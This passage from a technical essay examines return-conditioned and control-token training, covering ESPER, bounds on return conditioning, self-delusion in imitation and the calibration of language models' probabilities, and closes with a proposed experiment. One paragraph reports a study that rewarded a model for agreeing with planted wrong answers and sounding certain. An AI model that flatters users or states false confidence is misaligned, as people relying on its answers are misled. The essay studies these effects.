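1. One network sorts the recorded episodes into clusters, while another tries to predict each next state with the cluster as an extra clue. The first network's loss falls when the cluster helps to predict the agent's actions and rises when it helps to predict the environment. The clusters should therefore describe how the agent behaved and contain nothing about its luck.
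2. A further network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. A decision transformer trains as usual, but with these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the gambling game, ideal clusters would contain one action each. The bet would then be labeled −2.5 whether it won or lost, and a request for a score of 1 would produce the sure payment.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on this game and two larger ones. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly, except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. An agent can win by playing well or by stacking pieces on the right and hoping, and the data mix both styles. In 2048, a player slides numbered tiles together while new tiles appear at random, and earns 1 for building a tile of 128. The researchers also ran conservative Q-learning (CQL), a value-based method that deliberately keeps its value estimates low. The table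 gives the best average return for each method, with 1 as the maximum in every game:

| Game | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The decision transformer's Connect Four score is doubtful. According to the paper's text, the return-conditioned agent could not exceed 0.2, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. The other two games support the argument more clearly. In 2048, increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million steps did not improve the return-conditioned agent.

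ESPER also changes the meaning of the target a user enters. In a decision transformer, a target of 0.8 refers to episodes that happened to return 0.8, whereas in ESPER it refers to a way of playing that returned 0.8 on average, so the target can serve as a forecast of the agent's return. In the game 2048, users could set the agent's win rate anywhere between about 30% and 80%. But other networks now estimate the label, so its quality depends on them. Paster and colleagues warn that ESPER may fail where the environment is hard to predict, and that training two networks against each other can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

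### When return conditioning finds the best policy

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out how much chance the method can tolerate. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, episodes of H steps, and three conditions:

- **Coverage:** from every starting state, the requested return occurs in at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes.
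- **Near-determinism:** at each step, the reward and next state differ from their usual values with a probability of at most ε.
- **Consistency:** the target falls by exactly the reward received, as in the decision transformer.

With unlimited data, the average shortfall then has a limit:

requested return − achieved return ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

The agent plays optimally if nothing is left to chance after the start (ε = 0), the user requests the best possible return, and the data contain that return. Otherwise, the guarantee weakens quickly. With ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and 10 steps, the bound on the agent's shortfall is 1.2 points out of 10. With 100 steps, the bound is 120 points, which guarantees nothing because an agent could earn at most 100. Real shortfalls may be much smaller, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct problems in which the bound is right up to a constant factor.

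Two of their examples show how a correct prediction can lead to a bad choice. In the first, a safe action always returns 0.99, while a risky one returns 1 once in 100 tries and otherwise 0. A policy asked for a return of 1 takes the risky action every time and averages 0.01. Asking for 0.99 fixes this. In the second example, no request fixes the problem. A good action makes up 10% of the data and returns 1 with probability 0.9, while a poor action makes up the other 90% and returns 1 with probability 0.1. Both otherwise return 0. The two actions account for equally many of the episodes that returned 1, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 chooses each action half the time and averages 0.50. That is better than the data's average of 0.18 but well below the 0.90 it would average by always choosing the good action.

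Coverage can fail even when the environment has no randomness. In another of their examples, the first move leads to one of two places. In the better place, an agent can earn 1 point per step, but the recorded agent seldom makes the right moves, so it collects k points with probability 0.1ᵏ. In the worse place, an agent can earn only half as much, but the recorded agent collects k points with probability 0.25ᵏ. Most recorded episodes with 3 points came from the worse place, so asking for 3 points leads there. Only a return above half the number of steps points to the better place, and with 20 steps, fewer than 1 in 10 billion recorded episodes reach that level. A value-based method needs only examples of the individual moves, because it can add up their consequences.

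They found the same weakness in a simulation where a point moves across a plane towards a goal. Each step in the goal area gives a reward of 1, and each step in a ring around it gives a reward of -1. The data come from random walks, and those that reach the goal usually spend longer in the ring than in the goal. Almost no recorded episode has a positive return, and the return-conditioned agents did not learn to achieve one.

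Return conditioning also cannot, in general, combine the good parts of different episodes. Suppose some episodes reach a junction and then turn the wrong way, while others start elsewhere and turn the right way at the same junction. An agent that starts where the first group did has no complete example to copy, even with unlimited data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that value-based methods can pass the value of the right turn back to the steps before it.

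These results cover a single round of training on fixed data. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) study agents that repeatedly act, collect new episodes and train again. They prove that such agents converge to optimal behaviour in deterministic environments. Over a limited number of rounds, the agents also come close to optimal in environments that are close enough to deterministic. For unlimited rounds, they prove this near-optimality only when training starts from every situation that matters or when the deterministic version of the task has only one best policy. Neither assumption is needed for a variant that mixes some random action into each round, much as online decision transformers do.

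Štrupl and colleagues also find environments, further from deterministic, in which an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities makes the agent's success rate jump. This is worrying for anyone who trains in a simulator, because no simulator matches reality exactly. The proofs assume a finite number of situations and exact frequencies, so they don't cover errors from real networks or limited data. Štrupl and colleagues point out that Schmidhuber recognised the limitation from the start and suggested using expected returns where chance matters, which is close to what ESPER does.

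### Choosing a target

A user has to pick a target without knowing which returns came from skill. If the target exceeds every return in the data, as it did in some of Chen and colleagues' Atari games, the coverage α is zero and the bound no longer applies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that high targets within the data favour actions whose best outcomes are very good, even if their average outcome is poor.

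Russo shows that raising the payment threshold for success can first help and then harm. His example is a choice among 100 slot-machine arms that the recorded agent pulled equally often. Ninety-nine ordinary arms pay 0.5 on average, and their payments tend to be near 0 or 1. One special arm pays 0.9 on average, and its payments are seldom far from that.

The table works through a simplified version in which the ordinary arms all have the same distribution, from the middle of Russo's range:

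| Threshold | Special arm exceeds it | Ordinary arm exceeds it | Special arm's share after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.0% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 0.85 | 80% | 25% | 3.1% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% |

A threshold of 0.85 triples the special arm's share, because the special arm usually passes and most ordinary pulls fail. At 0.99 the special arm is too steady to pass often, so conditioning moves the agent away from the best arm. In Russo's version, the ordinary arms also differ in volatility, and a very high threshold favours the most volatile ones.

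For comparison, Russo defines a label that is faithful to the average payment. A payment of 0.7 counts as a success with probability 0.7, decided once by a random draw. Conditioning on this label always gives an average at least as high as before. In the simplified example it raises the special arm's share to 1.8%, which is safe but less than a threshold of 0.85 achieves. The general rule is

gain with the threshold / gain with the faithful label = √( Ĩ / I ) · correlation

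Here I is the action-influence under the faithful label, and Ĩ is the action-influence under the threshold label. The correlation compares how good each action looks under the two labels. A higher threshold can make differences between actions easier to detect, but once the correlation turns negative, the agent gets worse. Finding the best threshold therefore requires knowing the average payments, which return conditioning was supposed to make unnecessary.

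### Treating the model's own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a related error that occurs when the people in the data knew something the model does not. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The prize is equally often in either box, so a model trained on records of the expert opening boxes gives each box a probability of 1/2. It also learns that whoever opens a box finds a prize.

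Both predictions are correct for the expert. But if the model picks box 1 at random and then predicts what is inside, it gives the prize a probability of 1, when the true figure is 1/2. It treats its own guess as though it came from someone who knew. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. To avoid it, the model must treat its own past actions as interventions, written do(a), from which it learns nothing about the hidden facts:

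P( hidden | a, o ) ∝ P( hidden ) · P( a | hidden ) · P( o | hidden, a )

P( hidden | do(a), o ) ∝ P( hidden ) · P( o | hidden, a )

The observation o counts as evidence in both lines, but the choice of action counts only in the upper one.

They also simulated a gambler with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. Suppose the model imitates this expert, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should lower the probability that arm 3 is the best from 0.20 to 0.08. If the model counts its own pull as the expert's, the probability instead rises to 0.33, and the model is likely to pull arm 3 again. In two of three simulated runs of 20 pulls, this model settled mainly on a wrong arm. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best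 arm by the end of all three runs.

Ortega and colleagues see requests for a return as another case of the same error. In the gambling game, the user chooses the target of 1, but the model treats it as evidence that the bet will win. But the two problems need different remedies. Bayes' rule can recover the true odds of the bet from the model's predictions, because the record includes lost bets. It can't do this for the boxes, because the expert never opened a box with a frog in it. Whenever box 1 is opened in the records, it yields a prize, so the fact that a guess succeeds only half the time can't be calculated from those records alone.

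Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching, in which the model acts and an expert then says what the right action would have been. Training minimizes the log loss on the expert's answer. The expert must be available during training, and they considered it an open problem to learn the same thing from fixed records. They expect little harm where observations soon reveal the hidden facts, and none where the data contain no hidden common causes.

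*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* describes another problem, which can occur without hidden knowledge. A model predicts the result of a move from how the recorded players would have continued, but the conditioned model will make the later moves itself. Suppose the recorded players chose a coin toss in half their games and an opening in the other half. The coin toss wins half the time. The opening wins only with the right follow-up, which the players found 30% of the time. A model conditioned on winning chooses the opening with probability 0.3 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.375. It would then always find the follow-up, because every recorded win with that opening contains it. The model could therefore win every game by always choosing the opening, but it wins only 69% of them.

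The paper calls this predictor-policy incoherence. It proves that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions reduces the incoherence, removes self-delusions and leads to optimal policies in the limit. In the example, the opening's share rises to 0.55 after another round and 0.71 after one more. Decision transformers trained on simple games showed both errors, and retraining reduced them. The drawback, as with any repeated conditioning, is that the model learns to predict its own past behaviour.

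### How far the objection applies to text

The strongest reply is that chance plays no part in what follows a language model's action. When the model adds a token, the next state is the old text plus that token, so the condition of Paster and colleagues holds automatically. If the scorer is a fixed program, as in the toxicity experiments of Korbak and colleagues, every sentence that an exact conditioned model writes after "good" will pass the scorer.

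Russo gives a bound for models that are not exact. Let Δ be how far a trained model's log loss on successful episodes exceeds the lowest possible. Its success rate then differs from that of the exact conditioned policy by at most

√( M · Δ / 2 )

M is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the successful recorded episodes visit a state to how often the conditioned policy does. Luck makes M greater than 1. In the gambling game, a third of the episodes that returned 1 include a won bet, but the conditioned policy wins a bet only a sixth of the time. If the game continued after a won bet, M would be 2. In deterministic settings, including text generation, M is 1, so there is no penalty for distribution shift (a difference between the situations in training and those in use).

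Even with M = 1, the bound can be loose because Δ adds up over the whole text. With an excess loss of 0.0001 per token, a text of 200 tokens has Δ = 0.02, and the success rate is within 0.10 of the ideal. With 0.01 per token, Δ is 2 and the bound is 1, which any success rate would satisfy. The bound also compares the model only with the conditioned policy, which may be far from the best policy. For text, the reply removes the problem of luck between tokens, but chance can still enter through raters, users and tools.

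**Noisy raters.** When people disagree, a text can get a high rating by luck. Suppose a plain answer gets 4 out of 5 from 90% of raters and 5 from the rest. A joke gets 5 from 30% and 1 from the rest. The data contain both equally often, with one rating each:

| What counts as "good" | Plain answers after "good" | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | 50% | 3.15 |
| A rating of 5 | 25% | 2.68 |
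| A random draw with probability (rating − 1)/4 | 72% | 3.57 |
| An average of many ratings above 4 | 100% | 4.10 |

Conditioning on the top rating gives a lower average rating than not conditioning at all, because the joke divides opinion. Russo's faithful label prevents this. Averaging many ratings works even better, for the same reason that ESPER's averages do, but it requires collecting more ratings. With a yes-or-no rating, as in the Australian example, conditioning raises the approval rate, but some answers written after "good" would still fail.

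In a conversation, the next state depends on what the user writes. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that a high return in a game may reflect a weak opponent. Similarly, an easily satisfied user can give an assistant a higher score than its replies deserve. Scoring each reply before the user answers would remove this source of luck, but it would also ignore how the conversation went.

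The problem is harder when the people who wrote the training data knew things the model can't see. Suppose a company trains a model on transcripts of support staff who could see each customer's order on a separate screen. When the staff wrote that a parcel was at the depot, it nearly always was. A model without that screen learns to name a location and then continue as though someone had checked it. A "good" token doesn't help if customers approved of the staff's confident, correct answers. For language models in general, Ortega and colleagues distinguish the user's words, which are evidence, from the model's own words, which are interventions. Ordinary next-token training treats both as evidence. A model that writes a whole text alone still reproduces the data's distribution, but the error matters when the text has to agree with something outside it, such as the location of a parcel.

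Web searches and tests that fail at random add luck, while a calculator doesn't, because it always gives the same answer to the same question. This luck can build up over a long task. If success requires 20 tool calls to go well, each with a 90% chance, every successful episode reaches the last step, but only 12% of attempts with the same actions would. M could then exceed 8, and the earlier limit of 0.10 on the difference in success rates would grow to about 0.29.

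Rare disasters can sharply lower the average return even when M is close to 1. Suppose an agent can update a database directly, which works 98% of the time and otherwise destroys data, or make a copy first, which works 99% of the time and otherwise does no harm. A successful update earns 1 point, destroying data loses 100, and a harmless failure scores 0. If both methods are equally common in the data, an agent conditioned on success chooses the direct update 49.7% of the time. It succeeds in 98.5% of cases, but its average return is −0.01, while making a copy every time would earn 0.99.

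## Whether the probabilities can be read as confidence in an answer

People who ask a model a factual question want to know how far to trust the reply, but the model's probability for its answer can be accurate without measuring how likely the answer is to be true. A 70% chance of rain can guide decisions because the forecaster predicts the weather itself. A language model predicts texts about the world, and a conditioned model predicts the texts that a scorer approved.

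### Three different quantities

For an answer x, a user might have any of these in mind:

- P(x), the share of texts that give x
- P(x | good), the share of approved texts that give x
- the probability that x is true

In the Australian example, "Canberra" is the answer in a share of 0.50 of all texts and 0.75 of approved texts, and its probability of being true is 1. Plain training fits the share of all texts, and conditional training fits the share of approved texts. Neither fits the probability of truth unless the texts or the labels happen to match it.

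Some raters make the gap worse. Suppose each question in a collection has one true and one false answer, and the texts are split evenly between them. Raters approve 50% of the true answers and 80% of the false ones, perhaps because the truth is complicated or unwelcome. Then

P(true | good) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.25 / 0.65 = 0.385

A perfect conditioned model gives the false answer a probability of 0.615 after "good", which matches the share of approved texts that give it. A user who takes 0.615 as confidence would expect the model's most probable answer to be right on about six questions in ten, but it is wrong on every question. More data or a larger network would only bring the model's probability for the true answer closer to 0.385. After "bad", the true answer has a probability of 0.25 / 0.35 = 0.714, so in this collection the user would get the true answer more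 often by asking for a bad text.

Conditioning on approval multiplies the odds of the true answer by the approval rate for true answers divided by the rate for false ones, here 0.5 / 0.8. If raters approve true and false answers equally often, the share of true answers stays the same. If they approve only true answers, every approved answer is true, and P(x | good) becomes a measure of truth.

That last case is the one where a control token could supply real confidence. Suppose a program checks each text against an answer key and marks it "good" only if it is correct. On a question that wasn't in its training data, the model may be unable to determine the answer and have to divide its probability among several candidates. Log loss is then lowest, on average, when the division matches how often each kind of guess turns out to be correct, so a probability of 0.7 after "good" could mean a 70%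 chance of being right. Korbak and colleagues used no scorers that checked facts.

### Why log loss can calibrate whole answers

The argument that training on log loss produces calibration first concerned single tokens, but a user cares about the meaning of a whole reply. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample 50 replies to a question, without altering the model's probabilities, and group them by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as the same answer. They take the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence, and count the model as right if that group matches the reference answer. The model is calibrated if its accuracy matches its confidence at every confidence level.

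Their central theorem says that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of a certain simple kind would lower its log loss. The correction is the one in Kalai and colleagues' argument, a multiplication followed by rescaling, but applied separately to the questions at each level of confidence. Suppose the model has confidence c on some questions and gets a share a of them right. Multiplying the probability of every reply in the largest group by e^τ, then rescaling, changes the average log loss by

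log(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ

The slope of the loss at τ = 0 is c − a, confidence minus accuracy, so a small τ in the right direction lowers the loss whenever the two differ. If they are equal, no τ lowers the loss, because it rises on both sides of zero. For the model with a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.6, the best correction lowers log loss by 0.023 per question.

The existence of a correction doesn't guarantee that training will find it. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make a "Canberra" reply less likely, it has to adjust the probabilities for its first word, before it has named any city. To do this, it needs some internal estimate of which answer it will give. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with such estimates, at the start and at each later point, needs only a small extra calculation to make the correction. They then assume that training finds corrections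 that are easy to learn. They therefore predict that a model trained with log loss will be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers.

The prediction covers only the model's most probable answer. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect the whole distribution over answers to be calibrated, because there are too many possible corrections for training to find them all. This limits what a user can recover from a conditioned model, since rebuilding the base distribution also requires the smaller probabilities. Suppose the model correctly gives "Sydney" 0.875 after "bad", but splits the remaining 0.125 wrongly between "Canberra" and "Melbourne". It would pass a test of confidence in its most probable answer, but the reconstructed probability for "Canberra" would still be wrong.

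### Where calibration held and where it failed

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, on models from about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four collections, two of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics, after writing out their reasoning. For each combination of model, collection and answer style, they drew a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal, and an overconfident model's curve falls below it.

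Base models, which have only gone through pretraining, were well calibrated in nearly every case when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Small models did about as well as large ones. Many instruction-tuned versions were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident.

A closer comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B: one with only pretraining, one with supervised instruction tuning added, and one with DPO after that. The first two, trained only with log loss, were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory better than the idea that any tuning ruins calibration. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and it can't separate the effect of the loss at each stage from the effect of the data.

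Training with log loss was not enough to keep models calibrated when they reasoned before answering. Base models that were calibrated when they answered mathematics problems immediately became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning first. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but it led by only a small margin. For example, if 55 of 100 attempts reach the correct answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones, the model's confidence in the correct answer is only 0.55. Tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on the easier set of mathematics problems and overconfident on the harder set.

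The theory accounts for this, because a model that has to work out an answer can't predict it in advance. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five base models to predict each model's distribution of final answers directly from the question. Where the add-on predicted this accurately, the model tended to be well calibrated. If a conditioned model reasons before it answers, the theory also gives no grounds for treating the frequency of its final answers as confidence, whatever token comes first.

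### What follows for control tokens

Since a control token is part of the context, the theory should apply after "good" and "bad" as it does after any other text. Nakkiran and colleagues discuss a similar case in a technical remark about training data that mixes separate parts. They argue that a model should be calibrated on each part if it can predict its own answers and can tell which part a text belongs to. A control token makes the second condition easy to meet because it identifies the part.

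Nakkiran and colleagues did not test this inference about control-token models. They compared base and instruction-tuned models. The inference also concerns calibration against approved text, which may be wrong. In their study, the reference answers to trivia and mathematics questions were correct, so an answer that matched the reference was also right. They expect worse calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the correct answers there differ from what people tend to write. If raters share the misconceptions, using their "good" token could also worsen calibration on ordinary questions.

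Even if the scorer has the correct answer to every question, the model's confidence can mislead users, because approval changes the mix of questions. Suppose people attempt 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, writing one text for each, and the scorer approves 90 of the easy texts and 10 of the hard ones. A model with 70% confidence throughout might be right on 75% of the approved easy questions and 25% of the approved hard ones. That averages 70% over the approved texts, so the model looks calibrated. A user who asks easy and hard questions equally often would find it right only half the time. A good enough model would learn to be less confident on the hard questions, but they make up only a tenth of the approved texts, so overconfidence on them adds little to the loss.

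The argument can also fail if training goes on too long. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of language models usually stop before the loss on new text starts to rise, while developers of image classifiers often continue because accuracy is still improving. They think this is why image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident. A developer who stops training a conditioned model when approval is highest, without watching its log loss on new labelled texts, could also end up with an overconfident model.

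Quark fits the theory less well than conditional pretraining does. Even at Quark's optimum, the model's confidence would match a blend of its best samples and the original model, which doesn't indicate how often an answer is right.

### What researchers have measured on conditioned models

A brief literature search found no reliability diagram for a control-token or reward-conditioned language model, though one may exist. The available measurements are less direct.

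Korbak and colleagues came closest with their KL divergence from GPT-3, which is the average over GPT-3's texts of

log P_GPT-3(x) − log P_model(x | good)

For code, a Codex model replaced GPT-3, and "good" was put before each line. Conditional training was the only method that offered one of the best trade-offs between low divergence and a low rate of unwanted text on all three tasks. Filtering had the largest divergence of any method on personal data and Python style.

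Those results reflect general ability, and a low divergence from GPT-3 does not show that a model is well calibrated. GPT-3's texts are unfiltered, while the conditioned model predicts approved ones, so even a perfect conditioned model should differ from GPT-3. In the Australian example, suppose the reference model gives each city 0.50. A perfect conditioned model, at 0.75 and 0.25, then has a divergence of 0.14, while a model that ignores the token gets a better-looking score of 0.

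The format of the texts may add to the divergence. A model trained with a token before 99% of sentences gives only about a 1% chance to a sentence that starts without one, so unless the calculation leaves out the control tokens, every unlabelled sentence after the first adds about 4.6 to the log loss. Korbak and colleagues say that the measure favours models trained like GPT-3 and is sensitive mainly to gross failures such as repetition. In earlier trials, they replaced GPT-3 with text-davinci-002 and got very similar results, even though that model had lost variety on some prompts. This suggests the measure is too coarse to check individual probabilities.

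Their other measure, the entropy of the words in their samples, fell with conditional training and, less so, with filtering, while repetition within each text stayed close to that of standard pretraining. Unlikelihood training and the two weighted-regression methods preserved variety across samples but repeated words slightly more within each text.

The drop in entropy could be correct, since approved texts may be less varied than texts in general. But even if the model's samples were exactly as varied as the approved texts, that would not show that its probabilities are calibrated, because entropy does not depend on which answer gets which probability. A model that gives "Canberra" 0.75 and "Sydney" 0.25 has the same entropy as one with the two numbers swapped.

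Researchers often report perplexity as well, as Lu and colleagues do for Quark. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, and what it measures depends on which model supplies the probabilities. If the conditioned model predicts new approved texts written by people, perplexity reflects that model's own probabilities, and miscalibration raises it. In the more common test, the conditioned model writes the texts and another model calculates how likely they are, so the score doesn't use the conditioned model's probabilities.

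Scoring text by its perplexity under a judge model can reward collapse, where a model always gives the same answer. Suppose people name Canberra and Sydney equally often, and the judge assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A model that reproduces the even split gets a perplexity of 2.04, while one that always writes "Canberra" gets a better (lower) score of 1.67. The best possible score goes to a model that always writes the answer the judge rates most probable. A low perplexity therefore indicates that the text is fluent by the judge's measure, and a model with badly wrong probabilities can achieve it.

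In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that log loss can tie probabilities to a stated condition. They tuned 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on prompts that asked for one random number from a named distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and spread. One version of the training drew numbers from that distribution and applied ordinary log loss to them. Another used the exact probability of each next token as the target.

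They trained on 24 types of distribution and tested on 12 others, with 1,000 separate requests per prompt. They scored each model by how far its numbers would have to move, on average, to match the right distribution. Both versions typically cut this distance to between a half and a quarter of its earlier value, and they showed no statistically significant difference when trained for the same number of steps. The tuned models also gave more varied replies to open requests such as naming a random city, although some became worse at arithmetic.

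So log loss can teach a model to follow a distribution named in its prompt, including some types it did not train on. Following a control token such as "good" is harder, because the model has to infer from examples what "good" implies for each context, while "normal distribution with mean 0" fully defines the target. Baldelli and colleagues also measured only agreement with the requested distribution, not correctness, since a random number has no right answer.

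### Calibration after preference tuning

Conditional training can have an advantage here only if reinforcement learning and DPO distort a model's confidence. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, studied three models tuned with DPO and one, Vicuna, that they describe as tuned with RLHF. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The researchers took the probabilities of the four letters, rescaled them to sum to 1, and used the largest as the model's confidence.

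They report the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) · | accuracy − average confidence |

If half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7, that bin adds 0.10 to the error.

Xiao and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, temperature scaling, adjusts all the probabilities with one number, which reduces the model's confidence without changing which answers are most probable. The second is further tuning, with log loss, on the correct letters for 3,000 questions.

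| Model | ECE as released | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after further tuning | Accuracy before and after further tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62% → 64% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43% → 45% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62% → 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63% → 65% |

One explanation for the original errors is that preference tuning exaggerates people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer one reply to another, the tuned model tends to favour it by much more than 60 to 40. According to this explanation, the exaggeration carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

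The success of further tuning fits the case for log loss, since the training answers were correct and the models became better calibrated against the truth. Calibration also improved on a separate set of exam questions, where the calibration error fell from between 0.085 and 0.133 to between 0.023 and 0.069. But another result fits less well. When the models also had to predict the words of the questions, log loss alone raised accuracy to about 90% but left calibration poor. Training with log loss therefore does not guarantee calibrated answers. In this case, training may have continued past the point of lowest loss on new questions, as happens with image classifiers.

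The size of the original errors is weak evidence about tuned models in general, because Xiao and colleagues chose these four for their poor calibration. They report that the official Llama-3.1-8B did reasonably well. The letter test is also narrower than free writing.

A smaller experiment found hardly any damage to calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, with an extra reward for sounding certain. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily explain. A control model with ordinary supervised tuning on correct answers scored 0.099. The title overstates the result, as Sahoo partly concedes by calling the effect directional and not statistically significant. The experiment doesn't show that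 such rewards are harmless either, because the training was short and the model often corrected the planted errors before training began.

There is little evidence about calibration in the newest commercial models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the reports gave a calibration result, although OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did. The paper also points to a cause of overconfidence other than the reward. Instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier reply than when a user suggests it. A fair comparison of reward training with conditional training should therefore use the same chat format for both.

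Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish a model's probabilities from the confidence it expresses in words, such as "I am 80% sure". In some tuned models, the words are better calibrated than the probabilities. But conditioning on a desired score doesn't keep the words calibrated, because they are part of the text being scored. If half of all answers sound certain, and raters approve 80% of those and 50% of the cautious ones, then 61.5% of the approved answers sound certain. A model that conditioned perfectly on approval would sound certain equally often, even if its certain answers were no more accurate than its cautious ones.

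These results show that preference tuning often makes a model's probabilities less reliable as a measure of confidence, by widely varying amounts. None of the experiments included a model with control tokens, so they don't show whether using them would have avoided the damage.

### A test that would decide

A direct test would train several models on the same texts and compare their probabilities with the known frequencies of answers in those texts. The texts could be about invented people and places, so that the experimenters have an exact answer key and the answers appear in no earlier training data. Each question would have one true and one false answer, and the share of texts giving the true answer would vary between questions. Simulated raters would approve 50% of true answers and 80% of false ones, as in the example above.

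The experimenters would train one model on the plain texts and another on the same texts labelled with "good" and "bad" tokens, leaving a few texts unlabelled. They would tune copies of the plain model with reinforcement learning. One copy would be rewarded with the logarithm of the approval rate, with a KL penalty weight (β) of 1. Its ideal distribution would be the same as the "good" token's, so any difference in calibration between that copy and the token model would come from the training, not the target. Another copy would use a more ordinary setting, with a reward of 1 for approval and β = 0.25.

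The experimenters can work out in advance the probability that an ideal model should give to the true answer:

| Model | If 50% of texts are true | If 90% of texts are true | Texts to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.90 | All new texts |
| Tokens, after "good" | 0.385 | 0.849 | New approved texts |
| Tokens, after "bad" | 0.714 | 0.957 | New rejected texts |
| Tokens, with none given | 0.50 | 0.90 | All new texts |
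| Tokens, recovered mixture | 0.50 | 0.90 | All new texts |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward, β = 1 | 0.385 | 0.849 | New approved texts |
| Reinforcement learning, plain reward, β = 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.73 | None |

The recovered mixture row tests the token model most strictly, because an error in its token predictions or in either set of answers would make the result wrong. The model with the plain reward has no texts to match, so the experimenters can compare it only with the formula for its optimum and with the truth.

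Whether a plain model's probabilities match how often its answers are true depends on the choice of questions. Suppose that on nine questions out of ten, 90% of the texts give the true answer, and on the tenth, 90% give the same false answer. An ideal plain model assigns 0.90 to its most probable answer on all ten and is right on nine, so its probabilities can serve as confidence in the truth across this set.

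Conditioning on these raters would make the probabilities unreliable as a measure of confidence. After "good", an ideal token model gives its most probable answer 0.849 on the nine questions where most texts are right, and 0.935 on the one where most are wrong. It is therefore more confident in its one false answer than in any of its nine true ones, though it is still perfectly calibrated against approved text. The recovered mixture would restore the 0.90 and make the probabilities usable as a measure of confidence again. An experiment could test whether a real network is accurate enough for this to work.

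The way experimenters measure confidence could change the result. They should read the probabilities before any sampling adjustments and ask each question in several wordings. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that rewording a question can greatly change a model's spread of answers, so the probabilities for a single prompt may not reflect the model's uncertainty about the question. They compared six replies to one wording with one reply to each of six rewordings. With the rewordings, the model's uncertainty was a better guide to which answers were right, and accuracy did not fall.

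Their measure was the chance that a right answer gets a lower uncertainty than a wrong one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged. The expected calibration error has a different weakness, since a model can bring it to zero by stating its average accuracy every time. The experimenters should therefore add the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose two models are each right on 60% of questions and have a calibration error of zero. If one always states 0.6, its Brier score is 0.24. If the other states 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the rest, and is right at those rates, its score is 0.15.

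Two variations would address the main doubts about conditional training. The experimenters could make the "good" label rarer, from 60% of texts down to 1%, to see how quickly the probabilities conditioned on that label become unreliable. They could also include multi-step questions, answered with and without written reasoning. The basic version need not be expensive, since Korbak and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters, and Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration in base models with fewer than a billion.

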